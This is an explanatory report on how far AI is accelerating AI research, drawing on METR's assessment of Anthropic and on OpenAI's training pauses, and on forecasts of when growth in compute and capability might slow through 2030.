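People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly decided whether 16 experienced programmers could use AI on each of their tasks. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, a Japanese article about the trial, reports that the programmers expected AI to speed up their work by 24 per cent. It made tasks take 19 per cent longer, yet afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current models, but the mistaken belief is still a reason to be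 cautious about surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

Self-reported productivity gains have since become very large. The fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, by October staff using the company's most capable internal model reported being, on average, around 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double the figure staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The upper end in METR's 2026 survey of technical workers was only about twofold.

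Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the October answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into the informal Slack polls. In May METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. An individual's gain also differs from the company's. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at half of the work and leaves the other half unchanged, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of only 1.8 times.

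Company accounts could provide a measure of automation that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how much of a company's research spending goes to capital, such as chips, rather than wages. A rising share would suggest that AI was replacing research labour, but the share could also rise because chips had become more expensive.

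### Whether progress has become faster

In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with a private version of the report, which also gave a central estimate just below two but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

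METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is newer and more detailed than the August statement and partly supersedes it. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

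The main evidence is the growth in scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table combines results from Infobae and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Basis of the estimate | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
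| METR's estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The blogger thezvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, counting only publicly released models, one could still argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends heavily on models that outsiders can't test.

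#### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, which implies that software progress sped up considerably. If software used to provide half of all progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and compute kept contributing at its old pace, software progress must have become about 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to become 1.9 times as fast.

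METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace of progress to roughly 1.7 times its earlier level. Employees told METR that AI had helped mainly by assisting researchers and had so far made few fully autonomous contributions.

Faster progress does not show that the software loop can sustain itself. AI assistance could raise the pace once without making it keep rising, and Anthropic was still adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the threshold for a self-sustaining loop is a gain in research productivity of about 15 per cent per index point.

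METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would significantly hold back Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. The finding is consistent with the evidence of a worldwide chip shortage, since one company can outbid others for chips.

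#### How far outsiders can check the result

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreements within the METR team. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

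The index may also exaggerate the change because it covers tasks that are easy to check, which are the ones AI companies can most easily train their models to do. METR adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast by comparison. But these figures could understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

### Safety pauses as a balancing loop

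More capable AI agents can cause more serious incidents, which lead companies to restrict training or delay releases. Models of chip and power supply leave out this balancing loop. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Some other research resumed under stronger controls. On 7 August OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. In September it paused training of its most capable models (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, 2026) and shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). By mid-November Epoch AI had tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

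Restricting one group of models may barely reduce the total amount of AI research. In the week after the August restrictions, the computing power that OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power. By the company's percentages, total use in the workloads it analysed fell by only about 2 per cent. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. To slow overall progress, an agreement to do so would also have to cover how companies use the chips it frees.

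## Forecasts and surveys of when growth will slow

Forecasts of an AI slowdown cover different things. Some predict that training compute will grow more slowly. Others are about whether automated research will make software improve faster, and a few are about whether progress could stop altogether. Forecasts that sound opposed can therefore all come true. For example, compute could grow more slowly from 2028 while automated research keeps capability rising as fast as before. Most forecasts also depend on conditions, such as continued investment or no deliberate pause.

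### Training compute up to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (August 2024) examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. For each possible constraint, Epoch AI estimated the supply in 2030, the share one developer could obtain, and the largest run this would allow.

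| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several American sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The latency limit exists because each training step has to finish before the next can start. Developers can process more data in each step, but beyond some point this helps less and less.

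Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a 2030 training run by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of four, less precise arithmetic by a factor of two, and longer training by a factor of three, so the run would need roughly 200 times as much power as Llama, or about 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected power to limit scaling first, followed by chips.

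Training compute has since kept up with the forecast. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. The largest training run Epoch knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, but companies reveal little about their newest models, so the true record may be higher. Threefold growth a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025 would be enough to reach 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030.

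The 2024 analysis underestimated how much power would be available. It projected that American data centres would have about 30 gigawatts for AI in 2030, but the world's AI data centres had already reached about that capacity by late 2025. It may also have ranked the constraints in the wrong order, since memory chips seemed scarcer than power across the industry in late 2026.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, again found that growth could continue until 2030. It named three credible reasons why growth might depart from the trend: a change in investors' mood or in regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and automated research.

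In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues also expect no hard limit before 2030, but they give two different figures for how much training compute will grow by then. Their summary gives a 125-fold increase, while their main text gives a 3,000-fold increase if the present trend continues. At fivefold growth a year, a 125-fold increase takes three years and a 3,000-fold increase takes about five. Over five years, a 125-fold increase would mean growth of only about 2.6-fold a year, a considerable slowdown. They see investment as a major uncertainty. The largest training runs already cost about $500 million, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If this spending doesn't produce enough revenue, companies may cut it sharply.

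### Longer lead times

Writing for Epoch AI in 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued that compute would grow more slowly because larger projects take longer to build. Investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for a much larger one, and the wait gets longer as the projects grow. A constant delay would not have this effect, since companies could order earlier.

| What a company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
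|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new chip factory built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Edelman and Ho's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. They estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. If the first tenfold increase takes a year longer than that and the next takes two years longer, growth falls to 1.8-fold and then 1.6-fold a year. By this simple calculation, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute in about 2033 instead of late 2030.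 Edelman and Ho's own calculation gives about 2035.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Edelman and Ho think each tenfold increase might add only four months, which would reduce growth only to about 2.0-fold a year. They also point out that developers sometimes build much faster than usual. A company could also delay the effect on its largest models by a year or two by moving compute from other uses to training.

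Spending has since grown faster than they assumed. They put OpenAI's yearly compute spending at about $13 billion in mid-2025, and Epoch AI reports that the company committed to about $50 billion for 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compute spending has recently grown threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Some of the increase reflects higher prices, but physical measures show no clear slowdown either. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that the computing power added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The latter rate is down from sixfold in 2023, but the evidence for any further slowing is not statistically significant.

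None of this refutes the argument, which predicts the longest delays when companies need new chip factories. Growth in training compute could also slow because training runs may stop getting longer. A speaker in *AI in 2040*, on Epoch AI's podcast, points out that longer runs account for part of the past growth. The longest already last several months, and a company that trains for much longer risks finishing with outdated methods.

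### Running out of GDP

AI spending cannot grow faster than the world economy forever. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) calculate that if generative AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years. That revenue had reached almost $200 billion a year by August 2026, very roughly a thousandth of the world economy. You and Bye use the extrapolation, which they don't consider a reasonable forecast, to show that within six years either growth will slow or AI will have transformed the economy.

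Investment would reach the limit sooner because it is larger than revenue. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects capital spending of over $1 trillion in 2027. If this doubled every year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 7 per cent of a world economy of about $120 trillion. By 2033 it would be more than half. Companies would have to slow this growth well before then, unless AI made the economy grow much faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that even now, greatly accelerating chip production would require dramatic economic changes.

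*The tension between AI and productivity*, a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, examines whether AI's growing share of the economy will speed up growth or absorb capital without raising productivity. The second outcome could end in an "AI winter", a period when investors give up on the technology.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post, argues that funding cannot keep growing at the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth in training compute would take until about 2050. The post also predicts that natural text will run out at about the same time.

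Progress could continue even if AI's share of the economy stopped growing. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* estimates that hardware would still improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms threefold, so effective compute would grow tenfold every 1.6 years. But this assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast if companies had much less new compute for experiments. If the growth rate of algorithms instead fell in proportion to that of compute, a drop in compute growth from fivefold to 1.4-fold a year would slow algorithmic improvement to about 1.26-fold a year, and the tenfold gain would take about four years.

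### What slower compute growth would do to AI agents

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker made this assumption in November 2025 in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They wanted to know how a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon, which in their model depends on effective compute. If training and experiment compute grow together, the result is:

future growth of time horizon = future growth of compute × (past growth of time horizon ÷ past growth of compute)

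These are continuous growth rates. If the growth rate of compute falls by half, a time horizon that used to double every seven months will double every 14 months.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated the past ratio from OpenAI's models and computing budgets between 2018 and 2025. For the future, they used the company's spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute keeps growing at nearly its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. They assumed that growth after 2030 would stay at the rate projected for 2029 to 2030.

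| Task length | Success rate | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |
| One week, with diminishing returns to compute | 50% | 7 years |

The delays are longest for difficult milestones because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth has slowed. The forecast is also sensitive to how much additional compute helps, as the last row shows. If it lengthens the time horizon less and less, the delay for week-long tasks more than triples.

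#### Testing the link between compute and algorithms

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested only one part of their model, the link between training compute and the time horizon. They used two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same algorithms at several sizes. Over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, the time horizon rose at a fairly steady rate, with some levelling off at the top. This test can't show whether better algorithms depend on more compute. The historical trend can't show this either, because compute, staff and spending all grew together.

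An appendix adds human researchers to the model, using an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth rate of compute then reduces the growth rate of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50, so hiring at the usual pace would hardly offset the slowdown in compute.

AI agents that do research could change this result. With the same settings, research labour would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to make up for a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year. No company could hire people that fast, but it might add AI agents that fast. This version of the model uses an elasticity of substitution of 1. At a lower value, even sevenfold growth would eventually be too little.

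METR found that Anthropic's progress became about twice as fast even though its training compute didn't grow any faster. This suggests that the pace of progress depends less strictly on compute growth than the model assumes. But Anthropic's compute for experiments may have grown faster, so algorithmic progress may still depend on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker accept that their forecast would stop applying once a software explosion began.

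METR had expected a milder slowdown. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, predicted that limits on compute would somewhat slow the time horizon's growth, but that companies would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. It also predicted that AI would do a substantial part of AI research once the time horizon reached tens of hours.

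### Surveys about acceleration

In a 2025 pilot survey, METR asked forecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast by 2029, so that two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Bengio and colleagues report that experts in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20 per cent. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, gave 8 per cent. Their estimate rose to only 18 per cent for a future in which AI outperformed human researchers on projects lasting a month.

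METR's later finding at Anthropic makes 8 per cent look low but doesn't prove that it is, because the finding concerns one company and its comparison period is March 2024 to October 2025. The 8 per cent figure is for a threefold acceleration across the whole field, compared with 2018 to 2024.

A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, seems to expect growth in AI's power use to slow before 2030. Its median forecast, also reported by Bengio and colleagues, is that AI will use 7.4 per cent of American electricity by the end of 2030. At the country's 2023 output, that would be about 35 gigawatts on average, compared with the 100 gigawatts of demand that Ostrovsky calculated from the present trend. Data centres rarely run at full capacity, but they would have to average only about a third of it for the two figures to match.

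### Automated coding by 2028 or a slowdown from 2027

AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach a milestone it calls the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August.

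The August update includes a simple calculation based on how much AI speeds up programming. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already doubles programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make programming 20 times as fast. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

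However, the current speed-up is uncertain. Kokotajlo mentions a METR study that found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR believed its result was too low. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029, and starting from 1.04 to spring 2030. His estimate of the doubling time relies partly on surveys of Anthropic staff, who may exaggerate their gains.

The group also compared real progress with *AI 2027*, the fast-moving scenario it published in 2025. By its own measures, progress has been 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent, in early 2028.

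All of these dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without a deliberate slowdown. The forecasts also give some probability to much later dates. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, found that the model gave a 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. He considered this too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 per cent.

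The philosopher Toby Ord expects the benefits of scaling to shrink. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought developers could still increase the compute for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched the compute for pre-training, and then another tenfold. A developer that increased it tenfold every year would complete both increases by early 2028. Letting models compute for longer on each answer also brings gains, but costs rise steeply.

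In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord is also cautious about benchmark scores, noting that reinforcement learning mainly improves skills that developers can check automatically, which are also the easiest to test. Scores could therefore keep rising while progress slowed in other kinds of work. He does not rule out that new scaling methods could restore the old pace.

Ord and the AI Futures Project give different dates, but both expect a slowdown. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that compute and human labour will grow more slowly in later years. The group expects AI to automate programming before this has much effect, whereas Ord thinks the gains from scaling are already starting to run out. The order matters because an automated coder that arrived in 2028 could help compensate for slower growth in compute, but if it were delayed to the 2030s, researchers would have to develop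 it after their progress had already slowed.

The evidence from 2026 slightly favours AI Futures Project's forecast over Ord's. Ord had expected a small slowdown that year, but Anthropic's progress apparently accelerated. However, his main prediction concerns 2027 and later, and much of the acceleration was on the kind of easily checked tasks he warned about.

### Progress stopping altogether

Few forecasters expect AI progress to stop by 2030, but many don't rule it out. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) worked with Bengio and colleagues on four scenarios for that year. It considers all four plausible and gives no probabilities.

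| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but needs much help and checking | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistant that can correct its own mistakes on longer tasks | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law |
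| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

A stall could result from diminishing returns, a shortage of compute, a fall in investment or a lack of new algorithms. The aircraft comparison shows that a technology can stop improving in one respect because further gains, though possible, are impractical.

AI has already passed parts of the OECD's stalled scenario for 2030. OpenAI says its automated research intern can do some tasks that would take people days, though often with help. If progress stopped now, AI in 2030 would probably be somewhat more capable than the scenario describes.

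### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters have often underestimated how much companies would spend. Bruegel (2024) suggested that AI hardware could cost more than $1 trillion worldwide by the mid-2030s. Yearly capital spending on AI was already approaching that amount in 2026, though that spending includes buildings and power equipment.

Simple extrapolations of AI's abilities have also been too slow. METR's 2025 paper extrapolated from OpenAI's o1 model, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes, using a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, eight doublings would bring the time horizon to a working month in late 2029. At the 131-day doubling time METR has since measured for the period from 2023, they would take until late 2027. AI hasn't reached that milestone yet, so the faster trend could still slow.

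Individual forecasts have shifted a lot, both earlier and later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Kokotajlo's median dates for human-level AI, some of them inferred from his answers to related questions. His median fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 in December 2022. He then moved it later, before moving it earlier again in 2026. Because forecasts change this much, a difference of a year or two between forecasters means little.

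The main dates for a slowdown are still in the future: 2027 for Ord, about 2028 for OpenAI's projected compute and about 2029 for the limit on funding. The earlier errors about spending are only weak evidence against these dates, because companies could easily multiply their AI budgets while AI used a tiny share of the economy, whereas the next few doublings would require several per cent of world output.
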